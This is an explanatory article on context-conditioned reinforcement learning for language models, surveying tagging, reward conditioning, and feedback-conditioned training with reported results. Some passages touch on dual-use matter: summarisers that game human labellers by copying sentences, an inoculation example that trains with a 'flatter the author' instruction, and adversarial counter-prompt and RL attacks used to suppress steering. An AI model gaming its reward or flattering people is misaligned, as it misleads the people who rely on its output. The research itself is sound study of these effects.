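# Context-conditioned reinforcement learning for language models

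## What does it mean to condition reinforcement learning on context?

Context-conditioned reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a language model with extra context alongside the prompt, so that its response depends on that context. The context may be a quality score, a written comment, a set of preference weights or a requested level of effort. The shortest kind is a tag placed before the prompt. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann et al., 2019) gave a model the opening words "A knife" under two such tags. Under the tag Horror, the continuation began "A knife handle pulled through the open hole in the front" and later mentioned a scream and a spider. Under Reviews, it began "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well", followed by a rating of 4.0.

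CTRL learned to do this by imitating tagged text, without a reward, so it is an example of conditioning without reinforcement learning. Most of the terms for the reinforcement learning part come from standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### The language model as a policy

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a probability based on the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities along a response y gives the probability of the whole response to a prompt x, written π(y|x). In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a policy. A game-playing policy makes a long series of moves, each of which changes the state of the game. The RLHF Book, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, explains that an episode for a language model usually has only one action. The prompt comes from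 a dataset, the whole response counts as the action, and the episode ends when the response receives a single score.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, it might follow the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model to imitate example answers. It uses the same next-token loss as pretraining but leaves the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to write answers rather than questions. However, an example answer doesn't show which of two acceptable answers people would prefer.

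A reward model supplies that information. It takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, r(x,y). Developers fit the model to human comparisons, usually by assuming that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ is the logistic function. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if y₁ scores one point higher, it is about 73%. Because only the difference matters, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The comparisons are noisy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), people chose the best of four texts. On sentiment and summarisation tasks, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

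RLHF then trains the policy on this objective:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

The first term is the average reward over prompts from the dataset and responses sampled from the policy. The second penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference policy π_ref, which is the model as it stood before this stage. KL is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained one concentrates on responses that the reference would rarely produce. The weight β scales the penalty. At β = 0.1, a response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference loses 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, from its score.

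Ziegler and colleagues had several reasons to use the penalty despite this drawback. Their reward model had learned from text close to the original model's, so its scores could not be trusted for text that was very different. In the style tasks, the penalty also helped define the task, since the labellers judged style while the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. The penalty did not correct flaws in the reward, however. Their summarising models became "smart copiers", as the researchers called them, which copied whole sentences from the article. Labellers liked the result, possibly because copying is quick to check for. Lambert reports that many later training runs for reasoning, where a program can often check the answer, omit the penalty.

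Three algorithms for pursuing the objective come up again and again.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) samples responses, scores them, and computes the advantage, which is the difference between the outcome and the prediction of a second network, the value function. It raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. PPO also clips the update, so the gradient falls to zero once the ratio of new to old probability rises above 1 + ε for a positive advantage or falls below 1 − ε for a negative one. This limits how far one batch of lucky samples can move the policy.

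GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) keeps the clipping and drops the value function, a network that is typically as large as the policy itself, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and grades them against one another:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Four responses with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

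DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model or fresh samples. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using the reference policy as the baseline for both. Lambert describes it as a simpler way to solve the same optimisation problem.

Each of these normally yields one policy for one fixed objective. Ziegler and colleagues wanted positive sentiment in one task and vivid description in another, so they collected separate comparisons and trained separately for each. Conditioning on context is a way to put both behaviours in one model.

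### Three uses of a condition

With a condition c, the policy becomes π(y|x,c). The network doesn't have to change, because c can be extra tokens in the input. However, this notation can be misleading because it covers three quite different training procedures.

In outcome conditioning, c is a tag recording the score that a person or a reward model gave a response after it was generated. The model learns through supervised training to reproduce each response, including the poor ones, given its prompt and tag. When the model is used, the operator supplies the tag that marked the good responses. Whether this is equivalent to maximising reward depends on assumptions about the data.

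In objective conditioning the order is reversed. The tag comes first, the policy responds, and the reward depends on whether the response suits the tag. The reward becomes r(x,y,c), and the objective becomes

maximise E[r(x,y,c)] − β·KL(π(·|x,c)‖π_ref(·|x,c))

with the average now running over conditions as well as prompts. The effort settings of some released models rest on training of this kind. The algorithms carry over with small adjustments. In GRPO, for example, the responses in a group should share the condition as well as the prompt; otherwise a terse answer under "brief" competes with a long one under "detailed", and the group average means little. There is also a choice to make about the reference policy. If it receives c too, as in the formula, then whatever it already does in response to the tag costs nothing. If it does not, every change that the tag brings about incurs a penalty.

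The same tag can come from different procedures. "Short" could be a label that someone attached to short responses after they were written, or an instruction that the reward enforces. A label added afterwards describes the response, so the training data contains no mismatches, barring labelling errors. With an enforced instruction, the policy can still write a long response under "short", but it loses reward for doing so. In both cases, the property to measure is steerability, which is how far and how reliably responses change to match the condition.

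The remaining use is a training-only context, where the operator includes c during training and removes or changes it afterwards. The reward may ignore c. In inoculation prompting, for instance, developers add a training instruction that asks for an unwanted trait, aiming to make the trait appear less once the instruction is removed. Unlike in the other uses, the operator relies on how the model generalises to an input that this stage of training left out.

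The table applies all three to one prompt, "Summarise this article". The examples are invented.

| Use | Condition in training | What drives the learning | Condition at use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome conditioning | "Rated 2 of 5" on a poor summary, "Rated 5 of 5" on a good one | Imitation of each summary, given its tag | "Rated 5 of 5" |
| Objective conditioning | "Brevity 0.8, detail 0.2", set before the model writes | A reward that weighs brevity and detail as the tag states | Whatever weights the user wants |
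| Training-only context | "Flatter the author", with summaries that do so | Imitation or reward, under that instruction | No such instruction |

### Early origins

The main components date from 2019 to 2021. The models were small by present standards, but later methods still follow the same designs.

Control codes came from text generation. The survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) counts CTRL among the earliest studies in its field. The model had 1.63 billion parameters and trained on 140 GB of text. Each training sequence began with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Reviews or the name of a Reddit forum. These codes were easy to collect because the source of a text is usually known. Keskar and colleagues also added further codes, including a star rating for reviews, and *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) used high and low ratings to obtain positive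 and negative text from CTRL. The stars rate the product, and a one-star review can be very well written, so they are not a quality tag for the text. Outcome conditioning in the sense above needs a rating of the response itself.

In September 2019, the same month as CTRL, Ziegler and colleagues published the reinforcement learning half of the method. They used PPO with a KL penalty to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 against a reward model fitted to human choices. On a style task with 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. The policy was not conditioned on anything beyond the prompt, and each task used the same reward model for every prompt.

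Upside-down reinforcement learning conditions an agent's actions on reward, though not in language tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed that an agent take rewards as inputs instead of predicting them, in commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time". The agent can learn to follow these commands by using its past behavior in hindsight. Whatever it did between two moments earned some amount of reward, so that stretch of behavior is a correct demonstration of how to earn exactly that amount in that time. Every pair of moments gives a training example, and Schmidhuber estimates that a single trial of 1,000 steps yields about half a million.

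*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a toy problem. From the starting state, one action earns 2 points but leads to a state where the only move loses 1. The other action earns 1 point and ends the episode. The agent should take the first action if told to get 2 points in one step or 1 point in two steps, and the second if told to get 1 point in one step. The right action depends on the command, and the agent can find it by counting how often each action met that command in past experience. For larger problems, a neural network replaces the counting.

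An agent that obeys commands does not necessarily earn high reward, and Srivastava and colleagues say that their method does not formally maximise expected reward. They used two techniques to increase it. They trained the agent only on its best episodes so far, and during exploration they commanded it to achieve returns between the average of the top episodes and one standard deviation above that average. Training only on the best episodes meant that the agent might no longer obey commands for low returns by the end of training.

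In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to the architecture that language models use. They represented logged games and simulated robot runs as sequences of desired return, state and action, and trained a GPT-style model to predict the actions. When using the model, the operator enters a target return as a kind of prompt and subtracts each reward from it as the reward comes in. A chat response that gets one score at the end needs no subtraction, so the target can be a single tag.

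Decision Transformer's results were good but uneven. On Breakout, with 1% of the available game data, it scored 267.5 on a scale where a professional player scores 100, while conservative Q-learning, a leading conventional method, scored 211.1. On Qbert it scored 15.4, against 104.2 for conservative Q-learning. Chen and colleagues also tested whether the condition was needed by dropping it and imitating only the best tenth of the data. This did about as well on average on the robot tasks, where data were plentiful, but scored only 28.5 on Breakout, which suggests that the condition helps when good examples are too scarce to train on alone. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), identifies the approach's central limitation as trouble with stitching, which means joining the good parts of several mediocre runs into one good run.

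The literature has not settled on a name for these methods. The same textbook uses "return-conditioned sequence modelling". *DT-JEPA* (2026) uses "hindsight information matching", a generalisation in which the condition can be a future state or some other statistic of the run. Papers on language models use "conditional training", or describe policies as reward-conditioned, feedback-conditional, goal-conditioned or preference-conditioned. The labels differ mostly in what c contains.

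ContextRL, a 2026 method described in *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*, has a similar name but uses context differently. It presents a model with a question, an answer and two closely matched contexts, and trains the model to pick the context that supports the answer. The training signal is a loss added to GRPO; turning the same data into a plain 0-or-1 reward did not teach the model to tell the contexts apart. The context is evidence that the model has to interpret correctly, such as an image or the record of a coding session, rather than a setting that determines how it should respond.

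## How does a model learn from tags that record how a response scored?

In outcome conditioning, the score of a response never acts as a reward. It only decides which tag goes in front of the response.

### The tagging procedure

The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect text, either from an existing corpus or by sampling from the model.
2. Score each piece with human raters, a reward model, a classifier or a program that checks rules.
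3. Turn each score into a tag. A threshold gives two tags, such as "good" and "bad". Quantiles rank all the pieces by score and cut the ranking into equal bins, with one tag per bin.
4. Train the model by maximum likelihood on every piece, with its tag in front. This is the usual next-token loss, −log π(y|x,c).
5. Put the best tag in front of the prompt when generating.

Suppose a model writes eight replies to a complaint about a late parcel, and a reward model scores each one from 0 to 1. Four bins hold two replies each.

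| Tag | Scores of the replies | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (best) | 0.94, 0.83 | 0.885 |
| 3 | 0.70, 0.55 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.48, 0.31 | 0.395 |
| 1 (worst) | 0.25, 0.12 | 0.185 |

A model that fitted this data perfectly would respond to tag 4 by writing each of the top two replies half the time, for an average score of 0.885, compared with 0.52 across all eight replies. A single threshold at 0.5 would label four replies "good", with an average of 0.755. Finer bins make the best tag more selective but leave fewer examples to learn it from. No bin stands for a perfect score because no reply earned one. Asking the model for a higher score than any in the data is a separate problem.

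Most prompts in a real dataset have only a few responses, so the model has to learn what the top-rated responses to different prompts have in common. The tag can be a number, a bin, or a written critique.

### Tagging pretraining text

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applied the procedure from the start of training, whereas developers usually let a model imitate everything in its corpus and correct the result afterwards. Korbak and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, with a "good" or "bad" token before nearly every sentence or line of code. CTRL had used one code per training sequence. Tagging individual sentences and lines worked substantially better than tagging whole documents.

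The experiments covered three tasks, each with an automatic scorer. For toxicity, a classifier estimated the probability that a sentence was rude or disrespectful. For personal information, a detector counted items such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. For code style, a program counted violations of PEP 8, the style guide for Python.

Besides ordinary pretraining, they compared four other ways to use the same scores:

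- Filtering deletes documents with a low average score and repeats the rest until the model has seen the same number of tokens.
- Unlikelihood training keeps low-scoring segments but lowers the probability of their tokens.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's term in the training objective by exp(R/β), where R is the segment's score, so high-scoring text counts for more.
- Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting a learned prediction of the score.

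When the good token preceded the text to be generated, the model's samples had an average toxicity of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. Tagging was also the only method that no other method beat on both score and general capability in any of the three tasks. However, filtering produced cleaner code. The two regression methods improved only slightly on ordinary pretraining.

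Tagging worked better when it started earlier. On personal information, the model trained with tags throughout pretraining produced 1.3 detected items per 1,000 characters. Models that switched from ordinary pretraining to training with feedback produced 1.8 when they switched with 1.6 billion tokens left, and 2.3 with about 300 million left. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at this stage, but left it out because they couldn't get competitive results. Their experiments therefore don't show how tagging compares with well-tuned RLHF.

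The tagged models resisted attacks better than ordinary models but were still vulnerable. In ten rounds of attacks, another language model wrote prompts designed to draw out the unwanted text. The tagged models' scores for toxicity and personal information stayed up to ten times lower than those of ordinary models, but they got worse as the attacks continued, with no clear plateau.

Tagging slightly worsened one measure of capability, the KL divergence from GPT-3, which is lower when a model gives more probability to text that GPT-3 wrote. Korbak and colleagues suspected that the format was the cause, because GPT-3's text contains no tags. They put a good token at the start of each passage, but in the toxicity and personal information tasks the model had been trained with a tag before every sentence, and the later sentences in each passage had none. Leaving the tag off a random 1% of training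 sentences lowered the divergence slightly and barely affected the scores.

On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the tagged models were slightly more accurate than ordinary ones. They did worse on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The format may have contributed to the lower score too, because the researchers supplied one good token and then blocked the model from writing the tags that had preceded nearly every line in training.

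### Tagging the model's own samples

When the corpus is fixed, the top tag can only refer to the best text already in it. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) removes this limit by repeatedly training the model on text it generates. In each round, the current model writes new responses under the top tag, and a reward function scores them. The algorithm adds them to a pool of all earlier responses, ranks the pool again and reassigns the tags. The model then trains on responses from each tag.

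In the parcel example, suppose four new replies score 0.80, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.97. The pool now holds twelve replies, three in each bin, and the top bin contains 0.91, 0.94 and 0.97. The reply that scored 0.83 drops to tag 3, and the average score for tag 4 rises from 0.885 to 0.94. Because quantile tags are relative, the score needed to earn the top tag keeps rising as the model improves.

Quark also applies a KL penalty at each token against a reference policy that does not see the tag. Removing the penalty had little effect in the toxicity experiments, lowering the toxicity rate from 3.5% to 3.1% and making the text slightly less fluent.

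Lu and colleagues tested Quark on toxicity, sentiment and repetition, and compared it with PPO on the first two. Both methods started from GPT-2 large. In the toxicity test, each model wrote 25 continuations of each prompt. The chance that at least one was toxic was 52.0% for the original model, 4.4% after PPO and 3.5% after Quark. On story-writing prompts, which neither method had trained on, the rates were 61.0%, 4.8% and 1.8%. In the sentiment test, the models had to continue negative prompts positively. The model trained with PPO did so 43.1% of the time, and the one trained with Quark 46.6%.

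These differences are modest, and the classifier that measured each result had also supplied the reward, so human judgments are a better check. On the toxicity prompts, judges picked Quark's text as less toxic 12% of the time and PPO's equally often, with no preference in the remaining cases. They found Quark's text more fluent, by 28% to 18%. On the story prompts, they also preferred Quark on toxicity, by 15% to 8%. Quark therefore at least matched PPO in these comparisons, without a value network and in less training time. However, the models were small, and each reward measured a single narrow property.

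The repetition task had no PPO comparison. Unlikelihood training, which can penalise repeated tokens directly, beat Quark when each was used alone. Combining them worked better than using either alone, and human ratings of overall quality rose from 3.00 for unlikelihood alone to 3.87 for the combination.

### Why keep low-rated text?

One reason to tag bad examples rather than delete them from the training data is that they often contain something worth learning. A page with someone's phone number on it may also explain how a boiler works. Deleting the page would remove that explanation, whereas a tag lets the model learn from the page and still avoid producing the phone number when the good token comes first.

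The pretraining results partly support this. Filtering reduced capability more than any other method on personal information and code style, as measured by divergence from GPT-3. On HumanEval, though, filtering was the only method that matched ordinary pretraining when the model had 100 attempts per problem. The comparison is also imperfect because Korbak and colleagues filtered whole documents but tagged single sentences and lines.

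Lu and colleagues tested this more directly by changing what Quark trained on. The last column gives the number of different word pairs relative to the length of the text.

| Training data | Chance of a toxic continuation | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bins, with tags | 3.5% | 12.7 | 0.79 |
| Best bin only, with its tag | 1.4% | 21.9 | 0.43 |
| Best bin only, no tags | 14.6% | 14.2 | not compared here |

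Training on the best bin alone lowered toxicity further but made the text much less fluent and varied. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to a small set of responses. Imitating the best bin without any tags worked far less well. This fits the Decision Transformer results, where conditioning helped most when good examples were scarce.

A model can also learn from failures when responses are scored only as right or wrong. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced hindsight instruction relabelling (HIR), which rewrites the instruction to fit the model's output. If the model answers a question incorrectly, the new instruction is in effect to give a wrong answer, so the instruction and answer together become a valid demonstration. The idea is the same as in upside-down reinforcement learning, with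 an instruction in place of a target reward.

On 12 reasoning tasks, HIR averaged about 68% accuracy. A method that imitated only the correct answers averaged 56%, and PPO averaged 35%. PPO was a weak baseline, since it barely improved on the untrained model's 27% even after a heavy search over settings. The comparison with imitation is more informative, but HIR's lead there came mostly from a few tasks. On tracking five shuffled objects, HIR scored 61.2% and imitation 15.6%, while on dates and word sorting they tied.

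HIR also added two loss terms, one of which kept its sampling varied. Without that term, its accuracy on a task about geometric shapes fell from 90.3% to 47.2%, below the 66.7% that imitation achieved. Learning from failures therefore explains only part of the gains.

Because bad text is kept in the training data, the model can still write it, and anyone who controls the tag can ask for it. Lu and colleagues suggest erasing the low-score tags' embeddings, the parameters that represent those tags, before releasing a model. They acknowledge that this would not fully remove the behaviour.

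### What happens when the tag is missing?

Suppose that the model in the parcel example had also trained on the eight replies without tags. With no tag in front, it would write each of the eight equally often and score 0.52 on average. In general, an untagged policy that fits such data is a mixture of the tagged ones, weighted by how common each tag is:

π(y|x) = Σ_c p(c|x)·π(y|x,c)

Tagging a fixed dataset lets an operator control the quality of the model's responses, but it doesn't change the model's default behaviour. If the operator forgets the tag, the responses reflect the whole dataset on average, including the bad examples.

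This holds only if training includes untagged examples. Otherwise, a prompt without a tag is an unfamiliar input, and the result depends on the design. Korbak and colleagues trained their models to predict the tags along with the text, so without a tag the models would probably start by generating one, choosing "good" or "bad" about as often as the corpus did. The researchers avoided this by always supplying the good token and blocking the bad one. In Quark, the tag is only an input, and the training loss never covers untagged prompts. Every bin became less toxic during training because the pool filled up with better samples, so the model may have improved without a tag too. But Lu and colleagues evaluated the finished model only with the top tag.

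The safest remedy is to give the model a defined way to supply a missing condition, and recent work does this by having the model predict it.

### From two tags to hundreds

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended conditional pretraining from two tags to 844 and put them in a separate input to their model, Mancelle-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters. The tags describe what a text contains, such as a subject or a style, and do not rate its quality. As in the earlier methods, a program attaches them after the text is written.

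The labels come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of content. Castillo and colleagues used one with 65,536 features, built for Google's Gemma 3. They discarded features that were unclear, very rare or very common, merged similar ones into groups, and kept the groups that best covered the corpus. They split the training documents into segments and recorded which groups were active in each. During training, the model receives a segment's most strongly active groups as positive conditions and usually a random sample of its inactive groups as negative ones. The number of each varies randomly between segments.

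Three further choices make the model depend on the conditions and keep them separate from the text:

- An encoder reads the conditions, and the part of the model that writes text can look at the encoder's output but cannot change it.
- At 15% of segment boundaries, the researchers swapped in a continuation from elsewhere, so that the preceding text no longer predicted what came next and the conditions did.
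- The model also learns to predict the conditions of the next segment. If the user supplies none, it uses its own predictions.

The researchers then tested whether the conditions could make a response include a given concept. They set these conditions by comparing the features of example texts with and without the concept. A language model scored the responses from 0 to 2 on concept, instruction-following and fluency, over 100 concepts held out from training.

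They compared this with three common methods on other models: a prompt that asks for the concept, an adapter (a small set of extra weights trained for one concept) and a steering vector (a direction added to the model's internal activity as it writes). They also trained one Pythia model further on the steered conversations from Mancelle-3B's fine-tuning data, with the concept named in the prompt. The last column of the table shows results from a test in which another model searched for text that would suppress the concept when appended to the instruction. This test covered 50 of the concepts and used weaker steering vectors to keep the output readable.

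| Model and method | Concept | Fluency | Concept before and after counter-prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, conditions | 1.31 | 0.97 | 1.33 → 1.23 |
| Pythia-2.8B, prompt | 0.45 | 1.22 | 0.45 → 0.34 |
| Pythia-2.8B, adapter | 0.89 | 1.17 | 0.84 → 0.59 |
| Pythia-2.8B, steering vector | 1.11 | 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.36 |
| Pythia-2.8B, prompt after further training | 1.61 | 1.08 | 1.66 → 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt | 1.19 | 1.57 | 1.24 → 0.32 |
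| Qwen2.5-3B, adapter | 1.03 | 1.57 | 0.95 → 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, steering vector | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.87 → 0.73 |

Without an attack, conditions did about as well as prompting Qwen, a stronger model. Their lead of 0.11 is within the margin of error, and Qwen's responses were much more fluent. Conditions clearly beat the adapters. Steering vectors could reach a similar concept score on Pythia only by making the text nonsensical.

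The methods differ more under counter-prompts. Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its concept score, while prompted Qwen kept 26%. A prompt and a counter-prompt enter through the same input, so the model receives two competing instructions, whereas conditions enter through a separate input that the text cannot overwrite.

The Pythia model with further training steered more strongly than Mancelle-3B and still scored higher after the counter-prompts, even though it had no special pretraining. The comparison favours it somewhat, because its instructions had the same form in training and testing. But it held up less well against stronger attacks. When the researchers trained an attacker with reinforcement learning, the Pythia model's score fell from 1.65 to 1.14, while Mancelle-3B's fell only from 1.38 to 1.33. When the attacker could optimise input vectors directly, the Pythia model ended at 0.56 and Mancelle-3B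 at 1.06. So conditional pretraining doesn't seem necessary for strong steering, but it may help the steering withstand stronger attacks. However, attacks that wrote directly into the network's internal activity weakened Mancelle-3B about as much as the other models.

In a smaller experiment, Castillo and colleagues compared a 400-million-parameter version with a conventional model of similar size, trained on the same data. After attacks through the input, the conditioned model scored between 1.25 and 1.50 on concept, and the conventional one scored at most 0.83. The conventional model lacked both the conditions and the separate encoder, so the robustness could come from either or both.

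On general benchmarks, Mancelle-3B scored slightly below Pythia and far below Qwen. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it scored 35.0%, against 38.6% for Pythia and 57.0% for Qwen. On HumanEval it scored 14.0%, against 15.2% for Pythia and 68.9% for Qwen. Most of the gap with Qwen is probably due to training data, since Qwen trained on over 10 trillion tokens and Mancelle-3B on about 500 billion. Castillo and colleagues attribute the small gap with Pythia to repetition, because their model went through the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. They repeated the data partly because labelling takes a lot of compute. Labelling those tokens took 5–10% of the compute budget, and labelling enough text for a single pass would have taken about half as much compute as the pretraining run.

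## Can written feedback take the place of a score?

The tag in outcome conditioning can also be a written comment. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of comments that a grader might convert to the same reward of 0.8: "The response is redundant but correct" and "The response is compact but has many typos". The first response needs cutting and the second needs proofreading, but a model trained on the number alone gets the same signal from both.

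Comments can replace the score in the training loss, and models trained this way have performed about as well as those trained with GRPO, or better. However, the experiments still used scores or correctness checks to choose examples, comments or labels.

### What a single number loses

Some comments have no obvious score. For example, "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" could be 0.3 or 0.5. Luo and colleagues also point out that rewards from different tasks are hard to compare, because praise is easier to earn on a simple maths problem than on a difficult programming one. GRPO already avoids part of this problem by comparing only responses to the same prompt. Separate scores for correctness, brevity and spelling would also distinguish the two responses above, but someone has to choose the categories in advance.

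A score is least useful when every attempt fails, because GRPO then has no differences in reward to learn from. The error messages could still show that one attempt at a programming problem divided by zero and another ran out of memory. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) presents a method that learns from such messages.

The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much of the feedback's wording they keep. RLHF and DPO keep only which response someone preferred. The methods below keep whole comments and use them in different ways.

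### The comment as a goal

Luo and colleagues call their model a feedback-conditional policy. It learns in two stages.

In the offline stage, the starting model responds to prompts and a commenter writes a comment on each response. The model then trains on triples of prompt, response and comment, with the comment placed before the prompt between two markers. As with shorter tags, the model learns to reproduce every response, good or bad.

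Ideally, the model can combine what it learned from mixed comments. Even if few training responses are both correct and compact, some are correct and others are compact. Luo and colleagues compare this to an image generator trained on pictures of bananas on tables and men surfing, which can therefore draw a banana surfing.

In the online stage, the model receives a new prompt along with a positive comment and writes a response. The commenter then writes a new comment on that response, which replaces the positive comment in the training data. If the model was asked for a "correct and concise" solution but made an arithmetic error, it trains on the response with a comment that mentions the error. This resembles Quark's repeated rounds of sampling and relabelling, except that the labels are sentences instead of quantiles.

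The experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without instruction training. The maths problems came from Big-Math, a set of 251,000 problems, and the general reasoning questions came from WebInstruct. GPT-5-nano wrote the comments and scored each response. The GRPO baseline used these scores as its reward. The other baseline, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate only correct responses.

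| Training | Average on five maths tests | Average on three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional, offline stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

After the offline stage, the policy did slightly worse than rejection sampling. The online stage brought it level with the best GRPO result in each column. Its lead of 0.3 points is too small to mean much, especially since neither method did better on every maths test. The policy scored 25.0% to GRPO's 20.0% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for school students, but 7.5% to GRPO's 13.3% on the 2025 AIME.

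GRPO also learned from GPT-5-nano's scores, although a program can check most maths answers. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using the same judge. It doesn't show that comments can match GRPO trained with a reliable answer checker.

The paper's title accurately describes the loss but not the whole procedure. To build the offline data, the researchers sampled eight responses per problem, dropped the problems where all eight were correct or all were incorrect, and took one correct and one incorrect response from each of the rest. They then used GPT-5-nano's scores to choose comments for the pool of positive ones.

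The model learned to follow comments. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it scored 68.5% when given a fully positive comment and 17.1% when given one describing the response as incoherent and incomplete. The base model scored 63.8%, so training on bad responses did not prevent good ones when the comment was positive.

Control was less precise for other properties. A comment that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of responses containing code to 74.3%, from 22.7% under the positive comment. But accuracy fell to 53.9%, even though the comment called the solution correct and clear. This may be because responses with unnecessary code were more often wrong in the training data, so the model learned to associate the two.

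Comments about length caused a clearer failure. When the positive comments praised concise answers, responses got shorter during the online stage and training became unstable. Luo and colleagues suspect a loop in which short responses earn praise for being concise, and training on them makes the next ones even shorter. After they removed comments about length from the pool, responses grew steadily longer, as they do under GRPO.

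Casual comments in the style of an ordinary user also worked. In a smaller set-up, they gave 32.8% on the maths tests, compared with 35.3% for structured, expert-style reviews. But GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds, and real users may be less consistent.

### Comments on the training corpus

A comment can also describe a document that the model did not write. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extended the tagging of pretraining text to include such comments. Korbak and colleagues had used tags mainly to reduce unwanted content, whereas Cui and colleagues wanted to improve the model's maths, coding and general knowledge.

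Before training, a language model called Qwen3-30B-A3B scores each document from 1 to 5 for writing style, expertise, educational value, factual content and efficiency. It then gives an overall score and writes a critique of one or two sentences. The researchers put either the critique or a label from "low" to "high", based on the overall score, in front of the document. When the trained model is used, the operator supplies a favourable label or a critique such as "Flawless accuracy and deep expertise."

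They tested the labels at several stages of training. The averages below cover eight benchmarks for the first two rows and a different set for fine-tuning. In the first two rows, only the maths and code documents from one source, about 15% of the data, had labels.

| Stage, with a 7.5-billion-parameter model | Ordinary training | With quality labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining from scratch | 43.1 | 48.7 |
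| Further pretraining after 95 billion tokens | 46.8 | 53.1 |
| Fine-tuning on general data | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Fine-tuning on OpenThinker, a filtered reasoning set | 49.2 | 50.0 |
| Fine-tuning on long examples | 43.7 | 45.4 |

The gains were smaller in fine-tuning, probably because developers had already filtered that data, leaving less variation in quality for a label to describe. On the long examples, having the judge compare documents in pairs instead of scoring each one alone raised the average from 45.4 to 46.1.

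Cui and colleagues also continued training a 12-billion-parameter model that had already seen 12 or 18 trillion tokens. After 18 trillion, further training on code with labels brought the HumanEval score to 70.0%, about 10 points higher than ordinary training on the same code. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, training with labels did worse than ordinary training, scoring 55.3% against 60.0%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, both kinds of further training lowered the model's score from 92.1%, to 87.5% with labels and 78.3% with ordinary training.

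The paper's main claim is that labelled training can reach the same performance with up to 2.8 times less compute. This figure includes the compute used for annotation, estimated at two operations per judge parameter for each input or output token, compared with six per model parameter for each training token. The developers annotate the documents only once, even if they train the model on them several times.

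On the general data mixture, the amount of compute that labelling saved depended on the subject. Ordinary training needed 1.8 to 3.1 times as much compute to match the labelled model's coding results, and it never matched the maths results within the range tested. On general knowledge and reading, the labelled model scored only 1.5 points higher. Labelling the whole mixture gave almost the same overall average as labelling the 15%.

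The labelled models also needed a prefix to show their advantage. Without one, they performed about as well as ordinary models on the maths and code tests, as expected if tagging leaves a model's default behaviour unchanged.

Full critiques seemed to work better than labels, averaging 55.7 compared with 53.1. But the researchers also gave the ordinary model the same choice of prefixes at test time, which changes the comparison.

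| Prefixes available at test time | Ordinary training | Training with that kind of prefix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality labels | 46.8 | 53.1 | 6.3 |
| Critiques | 49.6 | 55.7 | 6.1 |

After training, critiques led labels by 2.6 points. But the ordinary model, which had never trained on the annotations, already scored 2.8 points higher with critiques than with labels, so training with critiques helped no more than training with labels. The 2.6-point lead also came mostly from GSM8K, where critiques led by 18.3 points. On MATH, they trailed by 5.1 points.

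The results support conditioning on quality, but they don't show that a model learns more from a critique than from a five-level label. Many of the critiques used at test time are little more than general praise, such as "A masterclass in technical documentation." More specific comments might have had a larger effect. Cui and colleagues note that their rubric was designed for prose and may suit code poorly.

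### The comment as information

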